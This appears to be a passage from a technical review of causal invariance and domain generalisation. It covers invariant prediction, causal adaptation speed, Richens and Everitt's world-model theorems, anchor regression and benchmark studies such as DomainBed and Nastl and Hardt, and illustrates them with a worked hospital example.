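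Javidian attributes the collapse to spurious features dominating a tight bottleneck. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a theorem in the same paper. The theorem implies that, for linear Gaussian data like these, a bottleneck computed from the exact source distribution would give the same solution whether it used all the variables or only the blanket. The gap must then come from how the method estimated that solution, so it is weak evidence about compression itself.

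In a larger simulation based on a 64-variable gene network, Javidian changed the distributions of three variables and hid a trait. The linear version of the method explained 57% of the trait's variance, while an ordinary neural network did worse than predicting the average. The simulated network was linear and Gaussian, which suits the linear method.

A Markov blanket can include effects of the target, so the target's relation to its blanket can change across environments even when its relation to its causes alone stays the same. In the hospital example, the blanket of Y contains both X and Z. A predictor trained on the blanket in hospital A predicts Y from Z whenever X and Z disagree, so in hospital C it is right for only 10% of patients. Using only the direct causes as input, which Javidian also allows, would avoid this, but the user has to know which variables are direct causes.

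### What each method keeps and what it has to know

| Method | Data | Keeps | Discards | Must know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant risk minimisation (Arjovsky and colleagues) | Several environments | Features with the same best classifier everywhere | Features whose best classifier changes | Which environment each example comes from |
| Causal compression (Wieczorek and Roth) | One distribution over two time series | Time points that add influence on the other series | Time points that add none | The order in time, and that no hidden process drives both series |
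| Causal information bottleneck (Simoes and colleagues) | One joint distribution | Differences in the input that would change the target if someone set them | Differences that only help to predict it | Which variables to adjust for |
| Causally aware bottleneck (Javidian) | One source environment | Predictive information in the Markov blanket | Everything outside the blanket | The blanket, and that the target's relation to it is stable |

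IRM requires the least causal knowledge, but it needs many environments and can keep a non-causal feature whose relation to the target stays the same across them. Its basic objective also does not limit the size of the representation, so an invariant representation may not be compact. The bottleneck methods do limit size, but they rely on the user or the order of events to distinguish causes from other predictors.

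The two kinds of method also differ in how easily a researcher can detect a mistake. A researcher with data from hospitals A and B can check whether the relation between X and Y is the same in both. With data from hospital A alone, the chains X → Y → Z and Z → Y → X fit equally well, so a causal bottleneck given the wrong chain would keep Z, and the researcher could not detect the error from that hospital's records.

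## What causal structure gives a learner that faces many tasks

Researchers have made three claims about how causal structure helps a learner that moves between environments. The weakest is that an invariant predictor is the safest choice for a learner that knows nothing about the next environment. A stronger claim is that a causal model adapts faster once data from the next environment arrive. The strongest is that any learner that copes with a wide enough range of changes must have a causal model, whatever its design or training. The first and third claims rest on theorems with demanding conditions, while the second is true for some interventions and false for others.

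### The safest predictor in the worst case

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, consider a learner with data from several training environments and none from the environment where it must predict. Like Peters and colleagues, they assume that some set S* of predictors is invariant across the training environments and that the target is a weighted sum of these predictors plus independent noise. They also assume that S* remains invariant in the new environment, which training data cannot test. They believe that no useful guarantee about an unseen environment is possible without this assumption or a similar one.

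Their Theorem 1 covers any new environment in which the distribution of Y given S* stays the same, however the other variables behave. Among all linear predictors, the regression of Y on S* alone minimizes the largest average squared error that could occur in any such environment. A second version of the theorem extends the result to all continuous functions, where the best predictor is the average of Y given S*.

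The proof takes any predictor f, which may use variables outside S*, and any possible environment. It then constructs a second environment in which Y and S* have the same joint distribution, but the remaining variables are independent of both. This environment is also possible, because Y still has the same distribution given S*. The remaining variables now carry no information about Y, so f cannot do better than the invariant predictor, which is the average of Y given S*. The invariant predictor has the same error in both environments, so f's error in the second is at least as large as the invariant predictor's error in the first. Since this holds for any starting environment, f's worst-case error cannot be lower than the invariant predictor's.

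In the hospital example, the constructed environment would be a hospital whose laboratory mixes up its samples, so that the result Z is a coin toss. This hospital has the same exposure rate as A. The table compares the invariant predictor, which uses only X, with a pooled predictor, which estimates the probability of illness from X and Z and is fitted to equal numbers of patients from A and B.

| Hospital | Accuracy, X only | Accuracy, pooled | Squared error, X only | Squared error, pooled |
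|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | 80% | 95% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| B (training) | 80% | 85% | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Mixed-up samples | 80% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| C | 80% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.53 |

The pooled predictor's guess always matches Z, even when X indicates the opposite, so its accuracy falls from an average of 90% in training to 10% in hospital C.

The theorem applies to any invariant set, whether or not its members are causes. The direct causes are one such set when no intervention acts on the target. If a learner wrongly assumed that X and Z together were invariant, the theorem would imply that the learner should use both, because that assumption rules out hospital C.

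The proof also holds only if the environment with uninformative variables could occur. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) reports that using a subset of the stable information can give a lower worst-case error than using all of it. It proposes estimating the worst-case error of every subset and choosing the subset with the lowest. Whether a learner should prepare for the worst case is a separate dispute.

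### Average errors and the yeast data again

An invariant predictor can also have lower average error than a pooled one if environments differ enough. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove this for a linear model in which Y is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, and Z equals γY plus noise. Only γ changes between environments. If γ averages zero, the pooled predictor's average error in new environments is at least as large as the invariant predictor's. If its average is not zero, the invariant predictor is guaranteed to do at least as well once γ varies enough. When γ varies little, pooling can be better because Z then predicts Y fairly reliably.

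The hospital example has a similar threshold, close to the one for description length. Guessing from X is right more often than guessing from Z if more than one in eight new hospitals resembles C and the rest resemble A and B.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues look for an invariant set by testing every subset of the predictors, as invariant causal prediction does, but they then choose the accepted subset with the lowest prediction error. If the training environments are identical, this method uses every predictor. The drawback is that it may include non-causal variables whose relation to the target has not changed so far.

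They tested the method on the same yeast data that Peters and colleagues used. Each problem was to predict one gene's activity from that of ten others, in a strain that lacked one of the ten. In 39 problems the missing gene was a cause of the target, and in 269 it was strongly correlated with the target but not a cause. Pooled regression did well in the first group but poorly in the second, where always predicting the average did comparatively well. The invariant method made reasonable predictions in both. On a dataset about schools, it only matched pooled regression, perhaps because the schools did not differ much.

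A learner with some labelled data from the new environment can still use the unstable variables. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues treat those variables as missing in the training environments, so that only the new data determine how they relate to the target. The method still uses data from every environment to estimate the invariant relation. In simulations where it was given the true causes, it usually predicted better than a regression on the new environment alone. They offer no guarantee for the method.

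### Relearning only what changed

*A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) examines how quickly a learner improves once it receives data from a new environment. It compares two models of a cause A and its effect B. One stores P(A) and P(B | A), and the other stores P(B) and P(A | B). Both can fit the training environment perfectly. If an intervention changes P(A), the first model has to relearn only P(A), but the second has to relearn both P(B) and P(A | B).

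They support this with a result about gradients, the adjustments that training makes to a model's parameters. If a model has learned a mechanism correctly and the mechanism has not changed, the parameters for that mechanism are already the best ones for the new data, so the adjustments to them average zero. Learning can then concentrate on the parameters of the mechanisms that did change.

If each variable has N possible values, a learner must relearn N − 1 parameters in the causal model after a change in P(A), and N² − 1 in the reversed model. For N = 10, these are 9 and 99 parameters. The number of examples a learner needs tends to grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so Bengio and colleagues expect the causal model to need far fewer examples.

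They tested this with N = 10 in 10,000 runs, making 100 changes to P(A) for each of 100 training distributions. Both models updated once per new example. The causal model adapted faster, and the gap was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples. With enough data the two models reached the same accuracy, so the causal model's advantage is for learners that have to adapt from little data.

Bengio and colleagues also use adaptation speed as evidence about causal direction. The learner assigns a probability p to A → B and 1 − p to B → A, lets both models adapt to the new environment, and adjusts p to reduce

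−log [p × L(A → B) + (1 − p) × L(B → A)]

Here L is the likelihood that a model accumulates while it adapts. A model that adapts quickly accumulates a higher likelihood, so p moves towards the causal direction that model assumes. The learner does not need to know which variable the intervention changed.

### When the reversed model adapts faster

Counting parameters does not fully explain the result. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, point out that the standard guarantees for gradient learning usually do not depend on how many parameters have to change. The guarantee they use instead depends on distance. After T examples, the expected error of the averaged model is at most

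(D/c + cB²) / (2√T)

D is the squared distance between the old parameters and the ideal new ones, c sets the size of the adjustments, and B is a limit on the gradient, with the same value for both models. The model whose parameters start closer to their new ideal values should therefore adapt faster.

Moving from hospital A to hospital B shows why a change in the cause favours the causal model. Suppose the model covers only exposure and illness, and its parameters are log odds, meaning the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't. The fall in exposure from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers the log odds of exposure by 0.85. By Bayes' rule, they fall by the same amount among ill patients and among healthy ones. The log odds of illness fall by 0.49. In the causal model, only the overall log odds of exposure change, so the squared distance between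 the old and new parameters is 0.85² = 0.72. In the reversed model, the log odds of illness and both conditional log odds of exposure change, so the squared distance is 0.72 + 0.72 + 0.24 = 1.68.

If each variable has K possible values, the change in P(X) appears K times in the reversed model, once for each value of Y. Le Priol and colleagues prove that when the intervention acts on the cause, the reversed model's squared distance is at least K times the causal model's.

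An intervention on the effect can instead favor the reversed model. Le Priol and colleagues consider one that gives Y a new distribution regardless of X. The causal model stores a separate distribution of Y for each of the K values of X, and all K must change to the new one. In the reversed model, P(Y) changes only once. P(X | Y) must also become the same for every Y, but the size of that change does not depend on the new distribution of Y. If the new distribution is far enough from the old ones, the reversed model therefore has to change less overall.

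They checked these results in simulations with 20 values per variable. When they drew the original distributions as Bengio and colleagues had, the causal model adapted faster after interventions on the cause, and the reversed model adapted faster after interventions on the effect. The causal model's advantage was larger, so it still adapted faster on average when both kinds of intervention were equally common. When they drew the distributions in a way that treats cause and effect symmetrically, the causal model had only a slight advantage after interventions on the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after interventions on the effect. With ten-dimensional Gaussian variables, the causal model adapted slightly faster after interventions on the cause, and the two models adapted equally fast after interventions on the effect.

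Causal models therefore do not always adapt fastest, and a learner that infers causal direction from adaptation speed can get the wrong answer if most interventions act on effects. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) compares models with more general structures and also finds that causal models adapt slightly faster than other structured ones. The causal models adjusted mainly the parts that the intervention had changed, as Bengio and colleagues' argument implies.

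### Compact descriptions for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its situation, acts and receives a reward, and tries to maximise its total reward. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) uses invariance to decide which parts of an observation the agent should keep. Its example is a robot that washes dishes. The dishes' position and how dirty they are affect the task, but the kitchen wallpaper does not. Two observations that differ only in wallpaper can therefore share one description.

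A description may merge two states if every action has the same expected reward in both states and the same probabilities of leading to each merged group of states. A description that includes only the direct causes of the reward usually doesn't meet this condition. In CartPole, a standard task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle. But predicting future rewards also requires their velocities, which affect the next position and angle.

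Zhang and colleagues prove that keeping the variables in the reward function and all their causal ancestors gives a valid description in every environment of the family. The environments must share underlying states, dynamics and rewards, and each must differ by an intervention on a single variable. Each observation must reveal the underlying state, and variables may affect one another only from one time step to the next.

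For linear relations, they find the ancestors as follows:

1. Run invariant causal prediction with the reward as the target.
2. Run it again with each variable found so far as the target, to find what determines that variable's next value.
3. Stop when no new variables appear, and keep everything found.

This procedure runs several searches, so each one needs a stricter significance level than a single search would.

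In a small test with three variables and three training environments, the method kept the two variables that mattered and discarded the third. Zhang and colleagues then set the discarded variable to new values. This did not affect the predictor that used only the two kept variables, but the error of a regression on all three grew with the size of the change.

For images, they train a network to split each observation into a shared part and a part specific to the environment. A second network tries to identify the environment from the shared part, and the first learns to make it fail. On a simulated running robot with two background colours in training, the method predicted what would happen against new backgrounds better than pooled training or invariant risk minimisation. With data from only one environment, the method could not identify which parts of the image to discard.

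They also trained agents to swing up and balance the pole. The observations included extra variables equal to the true state multiplied by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 in the test. Only the true variables were noisy, which encouraged agents to rely on the extra ones instead. Performance dropped much less in the test with the invariant method than with pooled training.

These results connect invariance with compression in the sense of keeping little information about the inputs. But how much information the learner can discard depends on the task. If the robot also had to choose matching curtains, it would have to keep information about the wallpaper.

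### How decisions reveal a causal model

A causal model can give a learner invariant predictions and fast adaptation. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) argue conversely that a learner must have a causal model if it copes well with enough changes. They consider an agent that makes one decision, perhaps after observing some variables, and receives a reward that depends on the decision and the environment. The agent's regret is how far its average reward falls below that of the best possible policy.

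The agent faces local interventions, which change a variable's value by a fixed rule without looking at other variables. Examples are setting the variable to 1, adding 5 to it or swapping 0 and 1. It also faces mixtures, in which each of several interventions happens with a stated probability. The agent knows the mixture but not which intervention took place. Richens and Everitt prove three theorems:

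- **Theorem 1.** For almost all such problems, the best decisions under every mixture of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that influence the payoff.
- **Theorem 2.** If the agent's regret is never more than δ, its decisions determine an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and some weak causal arrows may be missing.
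- **Theorem 3.** Conversely, a causal model that includes all common causes is enough to work out the best decisions for any payoff that depends on its variables, under any soft intervention. Small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret.

Their method for extracting the model varies the mixture until the agent's best decision changes. Suppose a doctor in hospital B must decide whether to treat a patient without seeing the patient's exposure or laboratory result. Treating an ill patient is worth 1, treating a healthy one −1, and doing nothing 0. The doctor should treat if the probability of illness is above one half.

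Now suppose the doctor knows that an intervention exposes the patient with probability q, and that otherwise an intervention makes the patient healthy. The probability of illness is 0.8q, so the doctor should start treating when q passes 0.625. An observer who sees only this switch can calculate that exposure causes illness with probability 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. Other mixtures reveal the rest:

| With probability q | Otherwise | Probability of illness | Decision changes at | What the observer infers |
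|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expose the patient | Make the patient healthy | 0.8q | q = 0.625 | Illness rate if exposed: 0.8 |
| Prevent exposure | Make the patient ill | 1 − 0.8q | q = 0.625 | Illness rate if unexposed: 0.2 |
| Do nothing | Make the patient ill | 1 − 0.62q | q = 0.806 | Overall illness rate: 0.38 |

The overall rate of 0.38 and the rates for exposed and unexposed patients imply that 30% of patients are exposed. Intervening on the laboratory result instead would not change the illness rate, so the observer would learn that the result does not cause illness.

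An imperfect doctor gives less precise information. If the doctor can lose up to 0.05 per patient compared with the best decision, the first switch could come anywhere from q = 0.59 to q = 0.66. The observer would then estimate that the illness rate among exposed patients is between 0.76 and 0.84.

Theorem 1 excludes some finely balanced problems. For example, a variable might affect how widely the payoff varies but not its average. Changing that variable would never change the best decision, so decisions could not reveal it.

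Richens and Everitt tested their extraction method in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a binary decision and two binary hidden variables, X and Y. They used decisions with limited regret to reconstruct the causal graph and the joint distribution. They then measured how the errors in each depended on the regret allowed, and compared them with the errors from random guessing. The simulation shows that the method can be carried out when regret is above zero. Because each environment had only two hidden variables, the results give little evidence about how practical the method would be for a large trained system.

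### What the theorems assume

The agent in these theorems knows which intervention, or which mixture of interventions, occurred. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes their result stronger, because an agent that performs well without this information could also perform well with it, by ignoring it. Any knowledge the agent needs when it is told the intervention is therefore also necessary for the harder problem of performing well without being told.

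But this kind of agent differs from an invariant predictor. In hospital C, an agent that knows the laboratory usually reverses its results can be right 90% of the time by guessing the opposite of Z. The invariant predictor is 10 percentage points less accurate there, and 15 points below the best accuracy in hospital A, so its regret exceeds a strict limit. The necessity theorem therefore does not apply to a learner that has only found an invariant predictor. Such a learner could know that X predicts Y reliably without knowing anything about how the laboratory works.

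The agent also has to do well under an extremely large set of interventions: all mixtures of local interventions on all the environment's variables, including those it can't observe. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with a smaller set to have some causal knowledge, but not the full model. The theorems do not establish how much causal knowledge a learner needs to handle a few realistic changes.

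Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its payoff. Predicting a label meets this condition, and so does the doctor's choice above if the payoff depends on whether the patient was ill before treatment. Treating a patient to cure them violates it, as do most reinforcement learning problems. They expect to be able to remove the condition, because its main role is to simplify the proofs.

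Even when all the conditions hold, the theorems do not show that training will produce a causal model. Theorems 2 and 3 together show that low regret under these interventions is equivalent to having an approximate causal model, so assuming low regret amounts to assuming such a model. Richens and Everitt stress that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data do not determine one. If both causal directions fit the agent's data on X and Y, and those data come from a single environment, no algorithm can guarantee low regret under every intervention without further assumptions. Whether language models trained on pooled text can meet the theorems' conditions is therefore a separate question.

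The equivalence is still informative because an agent's choice depends only on how an intervention changes the expected payoff, yet its choices together are enough to work out how all the variables that influence the payoff affect one another. Richens and Everitt suggest using this to extract understandable models from capable black-box systems.

### New goals in a single environment

A learner can also face many tasks in an unchanging environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that pursue different goals in such an environment. A world model here is a set of estimates of the transition probabilities, which are the chances of moving from one state to another after each action. The environment has finitely many states, the agent observes them fully and can eventually reach any of them, and the transition probabilities never change.

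A goal can consist of up to n steps that the agent must complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Theorem 1 shows how to calculate an estimate of each transition probability P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

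For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n = 51 and about 0.05 when n = 201. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. But the bound allows large relative errors for rare transitions, so an agent with limited abilities may know little about them.

The extraction method gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways. The agent's choice shows which way is more likely to succeed, and a series of such choices narrows down the probability. As with the doctor's switches, the observer needs to see only the agent's decisions, not its internal workings.

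Theorem 2 shows that agents concerned only with the next step do not need a world model. Such an agent could choose the best action for every immediate goal and still reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents need a model because of goals with several steps.

They tested a simplified extraction method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The average error in the extracted model was still low, and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

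The transition probabilities need not determine the causal graph. Suppose a state consists of two variables, X and Y, and X affects Y at the same moment. Almost any set of probabilities for the next pair of values is compatible with both X → Y and Y → X. An agent can plan perfectly for every goal without knowing which is right, but it would need to know the direction if an intervention changed X or Y. Richens and colleagues therefore conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Having many tasks is not in itself a reason to learn causal structure.

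*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses two restrictions in the original result, that the agent observes everything and that it always makes the same choice in the same situation. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the meaning of "world model" is still ambiguous, and that even a rule for choosing actions can be seen as containing an implicit model. On that reading, the theorem is less surprising than the original paper's title suggests. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

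### Causal invariance in human learning

Psychologists use "causal invariance" in a different sense. For Cheng, Liljeholm and Sandhofer (2013), it means that a cause works the same way whatever other causes are present, and they argue that people assume this by default. Suppose an infection makes half of otherwise healthy people ill, and a toxin does the same. If the two work independently, together they should make 75% of people ill, because the toxin affects half of those the infection does not. A different rate would suggest that the causes interact. In the sense that Peters and colleagues use, the mechanism of illness could include any interaction between infection and toxin and still be invariant, as long as the interaction was the same in every environment.

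## The case for using every predictive feature and broader data

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved that the invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case error when the remaining variables can change in any way. Many researchers doubt that a learner should plan for such extreme changes. They argue that real environments usually differ only moderately and that non-causal features carry useful information in most of them. They also expect pooled training to work well if the training data are varied enough.

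### The price of ignoring a useful feature

A doctor who ignored symptoms because they are effects of an illness would make worse diagnoses. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) defend causal reasoning in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, but they concede that predicting from causes alone discards important information. A non-causal relation can also hold in every environment a study considers, even if it would fail in others.

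In the hospital example, suppose Z agrees with Y for 90% of patients in a fraction p of new hospitals and for 10% in the rest. Guessing that Y equals Z is then right with an average probability of 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which exceeds the 80% from following X when p is above 0.875. Following Z is therefore more accurate on average if fewer than one new hospital in eight has the 10% rate, the same threshold as before. If p is 0.95, following Z is right 86% of the time on average.

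Z can improve a predictor that outputs probabilities even below this threshold. Suppose p is 0.75 and half the patients in each hospital are exposed. When X and Z disagree, the best predictor for this mix still favors X's value, but with a probability of 0.63 instead of 0.80. When they agree, it gives their shared value a probability of 0.90. Its average squared error is 0.14, compared with 0.16 for X alone. The error is 0.11 in hospitals with reliable laboratories and 0.25 in the others, so using Z lowers the average error but raises it for patients in the second group.

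These calculations require an estimate of p, which data from hospitals A and B cannot provide because both hospitals have fairly accurate laboratories. They also give a mistake in an unusual hospital the same weight as a mistake in an ordinary one. Someone who doubts the estimate, or who cares more about the unusual hospitals, can accept the arithmetic and still prefer X.

### Anchor regression

A learner can also compromise between the two predictors. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) observe that changes in real data are "seldom arbitrarily large" and that exact invariance reduces accuracy when changes are moderate. In their method, a single parameter, γ, sets how large a shift to prepare for.

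The method uses an anchor, a variable that comes from outside the system and makes the data vary, such as the hospital that each patient attends. With this anchor, the method chooses regression coefficients that minimise

average of (error − hospital's average error)² + γ × average of (hospital's average error)²

The first term measures how much the errors vary within hospitals. The second is large if predictions are systematically too high in some hospitals and too low in others. With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary average squared error, so the method is pooled least squares. A larger γ gives more weight to the differences between hospitals.

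A chain with real-valued variables shows the effect. Let X be noise with variance 1, let Y be X plus noise of variance 1, and let Z be Y plus noise of variance 1 plus a shift, which is +1 in one training environment and −1 in the other. Minimising the formula puts a weight of 1/(2 + γ) on Z and the rest, (1 + γ)/(2 + γ), on X. The next table gives the average squared error in new environments with different shifts.

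| Size of the shift in Z | γ = 1 (pooled) | γ = 9 | Very large γ (X only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 1 (as in training) | 0.67 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 10 | 11.67 | 1.66 | 1 |

For a shift of size t, the best weight on Z is 1/(2 + t²), so γ should equal t². A γ of 9 is right for shifts three times as large as those in training. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear models, each γ gives the lowest worst-case error over shifts up to a corresponding strength.

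As γ grows without limit, the method approaches instrumental-variables regression, a standard way to estimate causal effects from outside variation. In that limit, it recovers the causal coefficients if the anchor affects the target only through the predictors and is unconnected to hidden variables. If the anchor also affects the target directly, the method can still predict robustly, but its coefficients may not be causal.

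The guarantee covers shifts of the kind that the anchor produced in training. It assumes that the anchor adds amounts to variables without changing the relations between them. Hospital C violates this assumption because its laboratory usually reverses its results. The user also has to choose γ by judging how much larger future shifts might be than those in training.

### Pooled training on image benchmarks

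Domain generalisation means predicting in environments that are absent from the training data. By 2020 researchers had proposed many methods for it, but they had tested them on different datasets and with different networks. Some did not say how they had chosen a method's settings, so they might have used the test data to choose them.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test, DomainBed, and used it to compare nine methods, including pooled training and invariant risk minimisation, on seven image datasets. For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz withheld one environment at a time, trained on the others, and tried 20 random choices of settings per method. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

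They concluded that carefully implemented pooled training was at least as good as the best methods available. On four of the datasets, they also compared its average accuracy in withheld environments with the best earlier published result:

| Dataset | Environments | Best earlier method | Pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | Digits turned by six different angles | 97.2% | 98.0% |
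| PACS | Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs | 65.5% | 67.5% |

The comparison with earlier results is slightly biased toward pooled training, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier work on PACS and VLCS. Within DomainBed, however, every method had the same advantages.

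They also noted that in every dataset except Coloured MNIST, the environments change what the images look like but probably not their correct labels. For example, a sketch of a dog is still labelled as a dog. This limitation later became central to the dispute. *Spawrious* (2023) likewise describes DomainBed, apart from Coloured MNIST, as a test of generalisation to new environments and not of spurious correlations.

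*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports a similar result for clinical data. Specialised methods significantly outperformed pooled training only when researchers had added an extreme spurious correlation to the data. Pooled training then relied entirely on that correlation and did worse than chance when it reversed. Even in those cases, the specialised methods were far less accurate than a model trained without the added correlation.

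### Causal features against all features

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested whether causes themselves are better predictors in new environments, whereas DomainBed compared training methods. It used tabular data whose columns have clear meanings. The 16 tasks include predicting income, unemployment, voting, diabetes and death in hospital. The environments differ by task, and in the diabetes task they are racial groups.

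Nastl and Hardt sorted each task's features using published research, their own knowledge and a medical practitioner's advice. In the diabetes task, they judged four of the 25 features clearly causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A wider group of 17 "arguably causal" features also included obesity, diet, exercise and others that may influence diabetes but may also be influenced by it. They classed six features, such as high blood pressure, heart disease and having health insurance, as anti-causal, meaning that diabetes affects them.

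They then trained 42,000 models with standard and specialised methods, and chose settings using only data from the training environments. In all 16 tasks, the models with all the features were the most accurate in both old and new environments, up to statistical error. Models with the arguably causal features came next, and those with the clearly causal features came last.

A defender of causal prediction who expected this ranking might still be disappointed that the causal models did not generally lose less accuracy when the environment changed. The models with all the features had a significantly smaller drop in seven tasks. The causal models had a smaller drop only when predicting death in hospital, because they always gave the more common answer.

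Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones also improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks, even though anti-causal features are unstable. By themselves, they were no better than a constant guess in the training environments, and they did extremely badly in new environments in two of the tasks.

Nastl and Hardt also tested specialised causal methods. They could run invariant risk minimisation and four related methods on eight tasks, and none ever outperformed a standard model trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of the six tasks where they applied it.

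Part of the gap is probably due to how little information the causal models had. The clearly causal group contained four of 23 features for predicting income and five of 7,491 for predicting the length of a stay in intensive care. In seven of the 16 tasks, models using only these features mostly predicted the more common label. But this does not explain why the arguably causal features, which often made up most of the available features, never gave a clear advantage either.

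Nastl and Hardt trained another 460,000 models to check whether a few misclassified features could have caused the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the wider group, and tried 500 random subsets per task. Subsets clearly beat the full set on only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Leaving out which skill the question tested improved those predictions, although that skill surely affects the answer.

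They think the theory's assumptions seldom hold in data of this kind, but they do not regard their findings as refuting the theory. They argue that those who recommend causal methods should present real datasets where the methods succeed. They also point out that social scientists rarely expect causal relations to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved teaching results much more in Tennessee than in California.

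Nastl and Hardt offer a simple reason why using all the features might work. If environments differ only in how common each combination of feature values is, the best guess for a given combination is the same everywhere. A model that comes close to the best guesses in one environment will also do so in the others. This requires the target's distribution given all the features to stay fixed, as it does in many benchmarks but not in hospital C.

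### Did the causal features include the real causes?

Machlanski and colleagues replied to this study by examining three of the tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full feature sets. They compared how much each feature's relation to the target changed between environments. This relation changed most for many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had called causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, and hardly changed for many non-causal features. This helps explain why models with every feature did better.

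If a feature's relation to the target changes, either the feature is not a cause or the list of causes is incomplete. Invariance holds for the complete set of direct causes, and datasets rarely record all of them. Suppose vaccination also affects illness in the hospital example, but nobody records it. If 90% of exposed patients become ill without the vaccine and 40% with it, then 80% of exposed patients become ill in a town where a fifth of people are vaccinated, and 50% in a town where four fifths are. Exposure is still a cause, but predicting from exposure alone is no longer reliable.

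Machlanski and colleagues also ran a small simulation with one causal feature and several non-causal ones. A regression on all the features predicted better when the non-causal features kept their relation to the target, but a regression on only the causal feature predicted better when that relation changed sign in the test. This confirms that unstable features harm prediction when the reversal is large enough. However, the simulation calculates the target from both kinds of feature and simply labels the second kind non-causal. The result therefore depends on which features are stable and gives no evidence that stable features tend to be causes.

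The reply explains how the theorem can be true even though the causal models predict less accurately, but it is less help to someone choosing features. Even with research literature and expert advice, Nastl and Hardt acknowledged that their lists only approximated the real causes. Measuring whether a feature's relation to the target has changed requires labelled data from both environments, and users often lack labels for the new one.

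### Do the benchmarks contain a harmful shift?

A further objection is that models may score higher on benchmarks by using spurious features. Researchers have often found that models that are more accurate in training environments are also more accurate in new ones, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Many took this to mean that spurious correlations seldom do harm in practice.

In the hospital example, the choice of test could produce this pattern. Suppose several models differ only in how often they follow Z when X and Z disagree. As this frequency rises from never to always, accuracy rises from 80% to 95% in hospital A and from 80% to 85% in hospital B, but falls from 80% to 10% in hospital C. A researcher who trained the models in A and tested them in B rather than C would conclude that the most accurate model in training was also the most robust.

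In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. When these conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still showed this pattern, so they consider those benchmarks unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations.

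Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the risk with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many images show a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can score well on similar images but miss collapsed lungs in patients who have not yet been treated.

Even a benchmark with accuracy on the line can contain many examples on which models that are more accurate in training do worse in the new environment. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. They then searched for subsets of examples on which accuracy in training and accuracy in the new environment were most negatively correlated. The table gives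 the largest subsets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or below.

| Task | Examples from the new environment | Size of the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Findings on chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Tumours in tissue images (one of two test hospitals) | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Objects in sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 |

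For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 across all examples and −0.60 in the subset. Models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain lung-lining conditions or an enlarged central chest area.

A search for unfavourable examples might find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues tested the subsets on models that had played no part in selecting them. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so general difficulty does not explain the result. But the subsets do not show how often an entire new hospital would resemble them. For the full mix of patients, the model with the higher training accuracy was usually still the better choice, as the average-case argument implies, but it did worse on particular groups.

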